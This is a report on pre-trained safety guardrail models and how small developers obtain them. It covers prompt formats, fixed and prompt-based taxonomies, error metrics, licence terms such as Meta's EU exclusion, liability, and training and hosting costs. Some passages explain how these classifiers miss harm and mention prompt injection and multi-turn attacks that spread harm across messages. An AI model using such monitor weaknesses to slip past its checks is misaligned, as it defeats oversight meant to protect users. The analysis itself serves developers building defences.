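# Pre-trained safety guardrail models: how smaller AI developers get them and how far they depend on a few providers

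## What a guardrail model is and how it reaches a small developer

A guardrail model, or guard model, is a classifier trained to detect whether the messages people send to an AI system, or the system's responses, break a safety policy. It is separate from the main AI model, so a developer can replace either one without changing the other. Large AI companies train guardrail models for their own products. Most small developers lack the data, staff or computing power to train their own, so they download a model that a larger company has released or send their traffic to a company that runs one for them.

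A five-person company that sells bookkeeping software to shopkeepers might want to add a chatbot. When a shopkeeper asks whether she can deduct the van she bought in March, the company's code first sends her message to a guardrail model for the input check. If the verdict is "safe", the code forwards the message to the main model, which drafts an answer. The code then sends the question and the draft together to the guardrail model for the output check, and the shopkeeper gets the answer only if that verdict is also "safe". After an "unsafe" verdict, the code might show a stock refusal or pass the conversation to an employee. The company decides what happens, because the guardrail model returns only a verdict. In *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), Meta advised developers to check all inputs and outputs this way.

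The two checks need different prompts. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for its 12-billion-parameter guardrail Llama Guard 4, the input check must leave out the chatbot's answer, while the output check must include the user's question. The output check needs the question because an answer like "yes, about two spoonfuls" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the user asked.

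Waiting for a complete draft before checking it slows the chatbot down. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, avoids this delay by checking an answer while the main model is still producing it. It is a language model with two small classifiers attached to its last layer, which classify the text after every token (a word or a piece of one). The developer's code can then stop an answer mid-sentence.

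### From language model to classifier

Most current guardrail models began as general language models, which predict the next token in a text. The publisher, meaning the organisation that trains and releases the guardrail, trains this base model further on labelled examples. Each example pairs a prompt, which contains a policy and a piece of content, with the correct short verdict. Without this step, called instruction tuning, a small model may be useless as a guardrail. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before any safety training, its 3-billion-parameter base model flagged none of the violations in a set of test items.

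Meta's first Llama Guard is the model that set the pattern. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, gave every prompt four parts:

- guidelines, as numbered categories with a description of what is safe and unsafe in each
- the type of task (judge the user's message, or judge the AI's answer)
- the conversation
- the output format

To build the dataset, Meta took opening messages from a set of conversations that the AI company Anthropic had collected, and had one of Meta's language models write answers to them, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, the staff who attack its models to find weaknesses, then labelled the resulting 13,997 prompts and responses. Of the prompts, 3,915 concerned criminal planning and only 89 concerned suicide and self-harm. Anyone who used that first version in a mental-health product was relying on a model trained on fewer than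 89 prompts about suicide and self-harm, because Meta had held some back for testing.

Inan and colleagues wanted the model to judge content only against the categories listed in the prompt, so that a developer could shorten the list. In some training examples, they deleted categories that the content did not violate. In others, they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe".

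### Fixed taxonomy and policy in the prompt

A fixed taxonomy is a list of harm categories that the publisher builds into a guardrail model during training. The standard prompt for Llama Guard 4 lists fourteen, from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (code interpreter abuse). The bookkeeping company's code fills in a template with the list, the conversation and the party whose message needs checking. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed on a second line by the codes of the violated categories, such as "S1,S2".

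A correct answer to the shopkeeper's question about deducting a van arguably violates S6, "Specialized Advice", which Meta describes as ruling out specialised financial, medical or legal advice. The company can delete S6 from the list, and the answer should then pass if Meta kept training the model with deleted categories. Adding a category is less certain to work. Inan and colleagues reported success with new policies written into the prompt, either as descriptions alone or with two to four examples per category, but the model had still learned where harm begins from Meta's own categories.

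No single list of harm categories suits every product. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) points out that content about dating may be acceptable in a product for adults and wrong in one for children. The paper comes from the gaming platform Roblox, whose own taxonomy has 25 categories, including soliciting donations and directing users off the platform. Roblox had the means to train a guardrail on more than 384,000 examples and make it accept other people's taxonomies as well, which a company of five does not have.

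Alternatively, the developer can write the safety policy in the prompt, and the model applies it at each call. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models that work this way, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) contrasts them with OpenAI's older classifiers, which learn from thousands of examples that people have sorted under a policy. Those classifiers are never given the policy's text and have to infer the rules from the examples, so they must be retrained when a rule changes.

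OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains the procedure. The bookkeeping company would write a policy in four sections: an instruction, definitions of terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and a few short examples of borderline cases. Under "violates" it might list requests for help with forging an invoice or hiding takings, and under "safe" any question about which expenses a shop may deduct. The company puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the shopkeeper's text in the user message. The model writes out its reasoning in a separate channel, then outputs a 0 or a 1, or a short structured record with the number of the rule that applies. If a verdict looks wrong, the company can read the reasoning, reword the policy and run the same message again within minutes.

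OpenAI recommends policies of about 400 to 600 tokens for gpt-oss-safeguard and found that accuracy drops slightly when one prompt contains several policies. It also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can perform better, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for closer review, then runs a reasoning model on only that content. A small developer that downloads only gpt-oss-safeguard gets the reasoning model without the classifiers that select content for it.

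A policy in the prompt also moves the risk of omission onto whoever writes it. *SingGuard* (2026), the technical paper for another guardrail of this type, puts the design formally. The model computes a function

$$f_\theta(x, P) \to (y, z, c)$$

where *x* is the content, *P* is the set of rules in force, *y* is "safe" or "unsafe", *z* is an optional reasoning trace and *c* is the name of the rule violated. The value of *c* must come from *P* or be "safe". Harm that no rule covers may therefore come back as safe. If the five bookkeepers never think to write a rule about suicide, a desperate message from a bankrupt shopkeeper could pass their input check without a flag.

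In practice the two designs are hard to separate. OpenAI's guide groups Llama Guard with Google's ShieldGemma as "prebaked" models with fixed taxonomies. Calvi and colleagues classify ShieldGemma as adaptive but not Llama Guard 4, although Meta invites developers to customise the category descriptions in Llama Guard 4's prompt. Almost any of these models will accept a rewritten policy. A developer needs to know how widely the publisher varied the policies during training, because a model trained on only one list of categories is less likely to have learned to follow the wording of another.

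### The Shieldstral score

Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral AI released in August 2026, also takes its policy from the prompt but doesn't write out its reasoning. *Introducing Shieldstral* describes moderation as a yes/no question. Each request has an instruction (the context and how strict to be), a query such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the document to judge.

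The model then produces a single token. For that position a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Shieldstral's method discards all of them except the scores for "yes" and "no" and turns those two into one number between 0 and 1 with the softmax function:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Suppose the logit for "yes" is 2.0 and the logit for "no" is 0.5. Then *e* to the power 2.0 is 7.39, *e* to the power 0.5 is 1.65, and *s* is 7.39 divided by their sum, 9.04, or about 0.82. This is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the message counts as a violation. The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, which is 1.5 here. If a developer raised the threshold to 0.9, a message would be flagged only if the gap reached about 2.2, so this one would pass.

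Mistral AI calls the score calibrated, which should mean that about 82 of every 100 items scoring 0.82 are violations. The formula cannot guarantee this, because it would return the same 0.82 if the model had given "yes" a probability of 30 per cent and "no" 6.7 per cent, with the rest spread over other words. A developer would do well to test the score on its own traffic before treating it as a probability.

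Calvi and colleagues trained the model on contrasting pairs to make it attend to the query. For example, one training text approves a plan to set a house on fire while people sleep. The correct answer for this text is "yes" when the question is about encouraging physical violence, but "no" when it is about a neighbouring category. The full training set had about 54.1 million samples, compared with 13,997 for the first Llama Guard.

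Shieldstral answers one question per call. For separate verdicts on several policies, Mistral AI recommends one query per policy in the model's documentation, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, so ten rules require ten calls. In October 2026, two smaller publishers released models that score many rules in a single pass: Musubi's PolicyLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and Zentropi's CoPE-B-S1. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) call this type a "decision model" in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*. They recommend PolicyLM for live chat, where a model that writes out its answer takes seconds too long.

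### Three measures of error

At any threshold, a guardrail model misses some harmful messages and wrongly flags some harmless ones. Suppose the bookkeeping company tests one on 1,000 customer messages, 20 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags (16 of 20, or 80 per cent). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags (49 of 980, or 5 per cent). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (16 of 65, or about 25 per cent). About three out of four customers whom this guardrail stops have therefore done nothing wrong, even though its false positive rate is only 5 per cent.

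Precision depends heavily on how common harm is in the sample. If 500 of the 1,000 messages were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 94 per cent. Harmful material is far more common in many public test sets than it will ever be in the messages a bookkeeping chatbot receives, so precision on a test set is a poor guide to the share of flagged messages that will be false alarms in daily use.

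Improving either recall or precision also tends to worsen the other. At an intermediate stage of training, Calvi and colleagues measured 90.8 per cent precision and 46.0 per cent recall on one set of test items. After they added their computer-written examples to the training data, recall rose to 95.0 per cent and precision fell to 75.9 per cent. Publishers often report only F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which in this case rose from 61.1 to 84.4 per cent. A developer who minds false alarms more than missed violations might still have preferred the earlier version, despite its lower F1.

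### From free services to released models

Free classifiers predate today's chatbots. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, opened its Perspective API for scoring toxic comments in 2017, and OpenAI later added a moderation service. Both ran on the provider's machines and returned scores over the internet. Inan and colleagues gave four reasons why such services made poor guardrails for a chatbot: they did not distinguish between a user's request and an AI's answer, each enforced one fixed policy, developers could not train them further, and the models behind them were small. Classifiers trained on social-media posts also did markedly worse on real conversations between people and chatbots, according to 2023 work cited in *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026).

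Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023 as part of Purple Llama, a collection of free safety tools and tests. Meta said the aim was to "level the playing field" for developers who wanted to deploy generative AI responsibly. In *Announcing Purple Llama*, a short comment on the launch, Willison described the model as in effect an open alternative to OpenAI's moderation service. He was less pleased that Meta offered so little against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the main model will read.

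Other publishers followed. In 2024 NVIDIA released Aegis, which it made by training Llama Guard further, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Google and IBM released WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian respectively. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard came out in September 2025, a month before gpt-oss-safeguard, and Mistral AI's Shieldstral in August 2026. The models differ in what they check. WildGuard also detects whether the main model refused a request, and Granite Guardian can test whether an answer is grounded in the documents supplied to it. But Stepanov and Smechov observe that nearly all of them are general language models fine-tuned to output a structured verdict. Their own model, Opir, is an encoder model, a less common type that labels text without generating any and can therefore be much smaller and faster.

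### Three routes of supply

The bookkeeping company can get a guardrail model in one of three ways. The first is to download the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, and run them on a machine it owns or rents. Shieldstral fits on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Customers' messages stay on machines the company controls, and the model doesn't change until the company replaces it. The company pays to run the model, and the licence determines what else it may do with the weights.

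A small developer can instead call a hosted service, sending each message over the internet to a host that runs the model and returns the verdict. The host may be the model's publisher. Alibaba, for example, offers Qwen3Guard for download and also sells a cloud service based on the same technology. Zentropi also offers both a download and its own service, according to *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026).

Access on approval is the narrowest route, because the provider decides who may use the model. It matters most for classifiers that detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so a small developer cannot lawfully collect examples to train a classifier. OpenAI announced a tool of this kind in November 2026, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great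 Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI could train the underlying image classifier only through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, on access-controlled data from past cases. They write that platforms had until then relied on "fewer than a handful" of classifiers to find previously unidentified material.

### Weights, service and definition of harm

A developer who uses someone else's guardrail may depend on different organisations for the weights, the running service and the definition of harm. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, the documentation for a trial service, describes one such case. Meta trained the model. NVIDIA runs it under its own terms of service and states that it neither owns nor developed the model. The harm categories derive from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium.

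If the bookkeeping company built its chatbot on that service, any one of the three could cause it problems on its own. NVIDIA could end the trial, and the checks would stop that day, though the weights would still exist elsewhere. If Meta stopped developing guardrail models, the service might keep running for years with a model that nobody was improving. A later version with changed categories could start blocking answers about vans, even if the company hadn't changed its own code.

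Developers can define harm themselves by putting their own policy in the prompt, but a good policy is hard to write. OpenAI observed in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that even experienced teams struggle to turn a safety goal into precise rules. It published ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard on subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation that advised on the policies, said that developers are often "starting from scratch". OpenAI called the policies a starting point and said that they do not contain everything in its internal rules. A company that pastes them in is using OpenAI's definition of harm, though its staff can read and change it line by line.

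## What licences and access terms allow

A developer who downloads a guardrail model accepts the publisher's licence, a standard contract. Some licences let almost anyone do almost anything with the weights. Meta's terms for Llama Guard 4 are stricter and appear to exclude every company based in the European Union.

### Applying for Llama Guard 4

Meta distributes Llama Guard 4 through Hugging Face, a website where many publishers post their models. Applicants must first fill in a form with their full legal name, their date of birth and the full name of their organisation, "with all corporate identifiers". The form appears above the text of Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), with a warning to avoid acronyms and special characters, because applicants who make a mistake may lose access to this model and others. Applicants cannot edit the form after submitting it. According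 to Meta's *Hugging Face*, a guide to downloading from that site, the review can take a few days and successful applicants get an email.

The bookkeeping company therefore has to wait a short time, and Meta keeps one employee's date of birth on record. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta gets no access to the messages the company later checks.

### The Llama 4 licence

The licence costs nothing and allows commercial use. The company may copy the model, change it and train it further, and it owns the changes it makes. It loses the licence if it sues anyone claiming that Llama infringes its intellectual property. Otherwise, Meta may end the licence only for a breach, so Meta could not withdraw permission just because it lost interest in guardrail models.

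A product that contains Llama Guard 4 must prominently display the words "Built with Llama" on a related website, in the interface or in the documentation. This applies even if another company's model writes the chatbot's answers, so customers may wrongly assume that Llama writes them. A footnote is not enough, and Meta says it would not accept a mention that appears only on the last page of a four-page article.

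Another condition matters to a developer who outgrows the borrowed model. Suppose the bookkeeping company runs Llama Guard 4 for a year, uses the verdicts to train a small classifier of its own and then publishes that classifier. Its name must begin with "Llama", because the rule covers models trained on Llama's outputs as well as modified copies. (The rule also makes some models' ancestry visible from their names.)

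The best-known restriction in Meta's Llama 4 licence affects few small developers. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Llama 4's release needs a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. A start-up that grew past the limit later would keep its rights. But the count includes users of affiliates' products, so even a five-person subsidiary of a very large company could need the separate licence.

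Termination for breach is a more realistic danger. A company that loses the licence must stop using the model and delete it. A company can breach the licence without mishandling the weights, because every licensee also agrees to Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. The policy forbids, among other things, processing people's health information without a legal right to do so and failing to tell users about known dangers of the AI system. A chatbot's safety filter will eventually process a message about someone's illness. If the company had no lawful basis for handling that message, it would break both privacy law and Meta's terms, and Meta could order it to delete the filter.

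The policy also prohibits use in some fields, including military work and the operation of critical infrastructure. For example, Meta says a city's electric company may not use Llama to manage the grid, even if the company is officially certified. A small firm building an assistant for grid control rooms would be unwise to include Llama Guard without asking Meta, which considers exceptions case by case.

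### The exclusion of companies based in the European Union

In the Acceptable Use Policy, Meta withholds the right to use, copy and modify "any multimodal models included in Llama 4" (models that take in images as well as text) from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion does not apply to end users of a product that contains such a model.

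Llama Guard 4 reads images, and its model card, the document that describes it, calls it "natively multimodal". Meta distributes it under the Llama 4 licence, so the natural reading is that a company in Lyon has no right to run it. This applies even if the company's chatbot handles only text, because the exclusion depends on what the model can do and where the company is based. There is a little room for argument, because the policy does not list the excluded models by name and the model card does not mention the exclusion. But Meta has already applied an exclusion of this kind to a guardrail model. The *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card*, for an earlier version that also reads images, repeats the equivalent clause from the Llama 3.2 terms in its instructions for getting started.

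According to Meta's FAQ, whether a company may use Llama Guard 4 depends on where it is based. For example, two bookkeeping companies, one in Lyon and one in London, might sell the same chatbot to French shopkeepers. The London company may install the model to check the shopkeepers' messages, sell the product in France and employ developers in Paris to build it. If it has a separate French affiliate, that affiliate must stay out of development and distribution. The Lyon company may not use the model at all, though its staff may chat with the London company's product.

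Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" for its decision to withhold multimodal models from Europe, ITPro reported in *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* in 2024, before the first of these models came out. ITPro noted that Meta still planned a release in the United Kingdom, which has similar data protection laws.

Using a hosted copy would probably not get the Lyon company around the exclusion. NVIDIA hosts Llama Guard 4, and its *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* lists the deployment geography as "Global". But the overview also refers users to Meta's licence, and a host cannot grant rights that Meta has withheld. The company would have to claim to be an end user of NVIDIA's service, which is hard to argue when it builds that service into its own product. A cautious lawyer would advise using another model. The exclusion does not cover the older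 text-only versions of Llama Guard, although Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents Llama Guard 4 as the replacement for the larger of them.

### Apache 2.0 and the other licences

Apache 2.0, a general open-source licence in use since 2004, suits a small developer much better. It grants a perpetual and irrevocable right to use, change and redistribute the work anywhere and for any purpose. Anyone who redistributes the work must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark changed files. A company that only runs the model on its own server has almost no conditions to meet.

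OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Mistral AI's Shieldstral, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian all use Apache 2.0, with small additions in two cases. OpenAI also makes its models subject to a usage policy, and Mistral AI adds a sentence forbidding any use that infringes other people's rights, which the law already forbids. On the download page for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI promises that developers can build "without copyleft restrictions or patent risk". However, the patent licence in Apache 2.0 covers only patents that the contributors themselves control, so anyone else with a relevant patent could still sue.

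The terms for Google's ShieldGemma models fall between Meta's and those of the Apache group. To get ShieldGemma 2, a user must log in and accept the terms, according to the *ShieldGemma 2 model card*. Hugging Face then processes the request immediately, so nobody examines the applicant. But under the *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, Google reserves the right to restrict "remotely or otherwise" any use that it reasonably believes breaks the rules. It is hard to see how Google could restrict a copy on the bookkeeping company's own machine. A company that rents the model from a host is more exposed, because Google could put pressure on the host.

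The Gemma terms also require a developer to delete more after termination than Meta's do. The developer must delete Gemma and all "Model Derivatives", which Google defines to include other models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. A small classifier trained on a year of ShieldGemma's verdicts would probably count. Under the Llama licence, the developer would have to delete the "Llama Materials", but a separate classifier trained only on Llama Guard's verdicts contains none of these.

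NVIDIA's guardrails carry two sets of terms because NVIDIA builds them on other companies' models. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* (2025) places the model under NVIDIA's Open Model License and also refers to Meta's Llama 3.1 licence. NVIDIA made the model with low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains small matrices to add to them. With the settings NVIDIA lists, those matrices have about 3.4 million parameters, while Meta's base model has 8 billion. A developer must therefore meet both companies' terms. If it broke Meta's, it would lose the right to use nearly all of the model, and NVIDIA could not restore that right. Meta's European exclusion does not apply to this guardrail, because it reads only text.

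NVIDIA's newer guardrail, *Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety*, builds on Google's Gemma 3. It comes under a permissive licence called OpenMDW, together with Google's Gemma terms and list of prohibited uses. A developer who upgraded from the older NVIDIA model would be bound by Google's terms instead of Meta's, and might not notice the change.

| Model | Licence | Steps before download | Regional limit |
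|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Community License and Acceptable Use Policy | Identity form, then review by Meta | No rights for companies based in the EU, on the natural reading |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma Terms of Use and list of prohibited uses | Log in and accept, processed at once | None |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | NVIDIA Open Model License and Llama 3.1 licence | Separate terms for NVIDIA's trial service | None ("Global") |
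| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 and OpenAI's usage policy | None | None |
| Shieldstral | Apache 2.0 and a line on third-party rights | None | None |
| Qwen3Guard | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Granite Guardian | Apache 2.0 | None | None |

A small developer who finds Meta's conditions awkward has several alternatives. Four of the seven models in the table require neither an application nor acceptance of a custom contract. On paper, the weights are readily available, but help with using them may not be.

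### Support, and OpenAI's moderation service

OpenAI does not help developers set up or debug its open-weight models, whether they run the models themselves or rent them from another company. It also does not offer gpt-oss-safeguard through its own paid interface, so developers cannot get this help from OpenAI for any version of the model. They can ask questions on the Hugging Face community pages and report faults in the software that runs the model to that software's makers. OpenAI still labels the model a research preview.

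Other publishers are vaguer but promise little more. Meta invites people to report vulnerabilities in Llama Guard 4 and says it will "look into" improvements for future versions. NVIDIA tells developers to work with their "internal model team" to make sure its guardrail meets their industry's requirements, but the bookkeeping company has only five employees and no such team.

OpenAI's hosted moderation service has fewer requirements. A developer opens an OpenAI account and accepts OpenAI's API terms. OpenAI has never charged for the service, but it has changed the permitted uses. In 2022, developers could use it only on text going into or coming out of OpenAI's own models, which excluded chatbots built on competitors' models. By September 2024, when OpenAI added image moderation, it was offering the service free to all developers.

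A company that relies on OpenAI's moderation service only has permission to use it on OpenAI's terms, whereas Apache-licensed weights come with a permanent licence. OpenAI has already revised those terms, though the change was generous to users. gpt-oss-safeguard is not a straightforward fallback, because OpenAI says it can work alongside the moderation service but probably can't replace it where speed matters.

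### Who answers for a missed harm

Suppose a shopkeeper facing bankruptcy writes to the chatbot about ending his life. The guardrail classifies his message as safe, the main model gives a dangerous answer, and the guardrail passes that too. He comes to harm, and his family wants to know who is responsible.

The publishers use their licences to limit their responsibility for the models. Meta supplies Llama Guard 4 "as is", without any warranty that it is fit for a purpose, and makes the licensee solely responsible for deciding whether to use it. Meta also accepts no liability for lost profits or indirect losses. Google's clause excludes direct losses too. The permissive Apache 2.0 licence contains a similar disclaimer.

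Meta's licence also requires the licensee to indemnify Meta, which means covering its costs, against any third party's claim arising from the licensee's use of the model. If the family sued Meta as well as the bookkeeping company, Meta could claim its costs from the company. The clause's wording is not limited to copyright or patents, though a court might read it more narrowly because it appears under the heading "Intellectual Property". Apache 2.0 requires an indemnity only from someone who redistributes the work and chooses to offer a warranty on it.

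These clauses apply only between the publisher and the developer. The shopkeeper never signed them, so his family's rights depend on the general law. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Anyone who makes such a chatbot available to people in California must maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details. This duty applies whether the operator trained its own filter or downloaded one. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or 1,000 dollars per violation, whichever is greater.

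This statute exempts bots used only for customer service, so it probably would not apply to the bookkeeping company. It would apply to a five-person team selling a companion app. A guardrail model trained by someone else may well be the main part of that team's protocol, and the team would have to answer in court for the model's performance even though its maker has disclaimed responsibility for it.

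The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies more broadly and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect without proof of negligence. It covers medically recognised damage to psychological health but not purely financial loss, so the shopkeeper could not claim under it for a wrong answer about deducting a van. No contract can exclude this liability towards the injured person.

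Under the Directive, the family may be able to claim against the publisher, because the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It is unclear whether this exemption protects a large AI company that gives away a guardrail model while selling other AI services, and the answer may differ between Apache 2.0 and a custom licence like Meta's. Until courts decide, a small developer should assume that it will face the claim first.

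The company would also struggle to claim that it didn't know the model's limits. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4 reports an average recall of 69 per cent on harmful answers in English, which means the model missed about 31 per cent of them in Meta's own tests. The card recommends more complex systems for products that are highly sensitive to defamation, intellectual property or election falsehoods. In *Llama Protections*, Meta also tells developers that no single guardrail prevents all risks and that they should combine several. A lawyer for the family could quote that advice against a company that had only installed one model with its default settings.

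### Enforcement and refusals

Publishers may not enforce their licence terms, but there is some evidence that Meta has enforced its European exclusion. When Llama 3.2 came out, Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reported that the Hugging Face pages for its multimodal models carried a notice that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU". Meta therefore enforced the rule at the point of download, at least then and for those models, but this doesn't prove that it blocks Llama Guard 4 in the same way or pursues European companies that obtain a copy elsewhere. A company in Lyon that managed to download Llama Guard 4 would still have no licence for it, and might discover this only when a large customer's lawyers asked to see one.

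Refusals are harder to judge. In a forum post, *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a self-taught student describes being turned down for every version of Llama 3.0 and 3.1 they requested, and asks what the criteria are and whether they can appeal. Contributors to another thread, *Rejected and No Way of Resubmitting?*, suspect they were rejected for giving a vague affiliation or using the word "student", though one of them had given the same answer for Llama 3.3 and was approved. Another was approved on Meta's website but rejected on Hugging Face for the same request, which looks more like a clumsy process than a policy. Mistakes can also be hard to correct. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, an applicant for a different Meta model explains that Hugging Face will not accept a second application after a rejection.

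None of these people was applying for Llama Guard 4. Their posts show that refusals happen and that some applicants cannot find out why. The refusal rate cannot be estimated from the posts, because people who get access without trouble seldom write about it on a forum. Neither the form nor the licence lists the grounds for refusal, so a two-person start-up without a registered company name cannot know in advance whether it will get access. It can download Shieldstral or Qwen3Guard immediately, without approval, if it has a machine to run them on.

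## What it costs to train, run or rent a guardrail model

The computing time needed to train a guardrail model is fairly cheap. When a company of five borrows a model instead, the reason is more likely to be a lack of reliable labelled examples and the staff time to produce them than the price of computing.

### Training

Meta trained the first Llama Guard on one machine with eight 80-gigabyte graphics cards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. If each card manages 100 trillion operations a second, the machine could train a 7-billion-parameter model once on all 13,997 of Meta's examples in under an hour, even if every example were 4,096 tokens long.

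Adapting an existing guardrail can take even less. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) further trained three 8-billion-parameter guardrails, from Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba, to catch attacks that a user spreads over many messages. The training set had only 779 conversations, which came to 15.7 million tokens in full. Kim also tried keeping only the user's messages, as a list, which cut the total to 169,000 tokens. By the same rule of thumb, three passes through the shorter version would take one card about four minutes.

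The results varied widely between models. Qwen3Guard's recall was 93.8 per cent with the user's messages in a bulleted list, against 54.9 per cent after training on whole conversations. The same change cut Llama Guard 3's recall from 75.1 to 24.1 per cent. A developer who tried the method on Llama Guard without a good test set could have unknowingly deployed a much worse filter.

Shieldstral is at the other end of the scale, with about 54.1 million training samples. Assuming 500 tokens per sample and a single pass, training a 3-billion-parameter model would take roughly 1,350 hours on one GPU, or a week on eight. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $2,700. Failed experiments could multiply the cost several times, but many small companies could still afford it.

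Language models have also made training examples cheaper. Stepanov and Smechov, of Knowledgator and Wordcab, used a language model to write 30 unsafe prompts for each entry in their taxonomy. They used three models to check whether rewritten prompts were still unsafe, and one of the three also to translate the material. They combined the results with parts of two public collections, from NVIDIA and Ai2, to make training sets of 213,809 to 1.1 million examples.

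Across 12 tests, the largest Opir model averaged 0.805 on macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the "safe" and "unsafe" classes), almost level with the 0.806 of NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter guardrail. But four of those tests come from two public collections that also supplied part of Opir's training data. Opir averages 0.90 on those four and 0.76 on the other eight, while NVIDIA's model averages 0.84 and 0.79. Two people can evidently train a competitive guardrail, though the overall average overstates how well theirs performs.

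Public data also needs work after it is collected. Mistral AI found that public safety datasets differ in their categories, labels and annotation rules. Its engineers converted each dataset to a common format and decided how strict the labels should be for each source, choosing strict labels for attempts to trick a model and lenient ones for data about the quality of answers. These decisions require someone who understands the policy well.

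The scarcest input is probably a trustworthy test set drawn from the product's own traffic. If the bookkeeping company wants to measure its guardrail's recall to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, and the true figure is around 80 per cent, it needs about 250 harmful messages. If 2 per cent of its messages are harmful, someone must read about 12,500 to find them, which takes about 104 hours at 30 seconds each. Downloading a finished model saves the company from collecting training examples, but it still needs this test set.

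### Hardware and delay

The size of a model's weights largely determines which graphics card a developer needs. At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so an encoder with 300 million parameters needs 0.6 gigabytes. Shieldstral needs about 6 gigabytes, which leaves spare memory on its 16-gigabyte card, and Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, needs 24. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard would need 240 gigabytes at that precision, but OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in a compressed format of about four bits per parameter. This reduces the weights to roughly 60 gigabytes, which fit on one 80-gigabyte card.

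Stepanov and Smechov timed several guardrails on texts of 1,024 tokens:

| Model | Type | Median delay (milliseconds) | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opir-edge | Encoder, under 100 million parameters | 9 | 499 |
| Opir-multitask-large | Encoder | 26 | 51 |
| GLiGuard | Encoder, 300 million parameters | 29 | 43 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Language model, 8 billion parameters | 91 | 65 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | Language model, 8 billion parameters | 98 | 62 |

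They write that all their models are at least ten times faster than NVIDIA's Nemotron guardrail, but their measurements support this only for the smallest. The largest responds about four times faster than Nemotron but processes fewer texts per second, perhaps because the two ran on different serving software. An encoder of this size is worth considering for a developer who wants to shorten users' wait, but it may not reduce the hardware needed on a busy server.

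A guardrail model can run without a graphics card if nobody is waiting for the result. The developers of AgentGuard, an open-source tool that checks messages between AI agents, wanted 95 per cent of checks to finish within 15 milliseconds. AgentGuard's *Latency and deployment modes* puts the figure on an ordinary processor at about 2 to 3 seconds. The project now recommends using an ordinary processor only for offline work or light traffic.

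Published delays are often measured on much better hardware than the bookkeeping company's cheap card. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* timed models on B200-class cards, NVIDIA's expensive data-centre hardware, with one request at a time. The testing firm worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which sells the cards and publishes several of the models, although the firm says its analysis was independent. The bookkeeping company should expect longer delays, particularly when many customers write at once.

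How noticeable a guardrail's delay is to a customer depends on how long the main model takes to respond. In *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, zihaoliu measured NeMo Guardrails, an open-source framework for adding safety checks to an AI application. It made three model calls per request instead of one, so zihaoliu expected the wait to triple. The median wait rose by only 443 milliseconds, or 6.8 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. These figures imply that an unguarded request took about six and a half seconds. The same 443 milliseconds would nearly double the wait in an application that answers in half a second.

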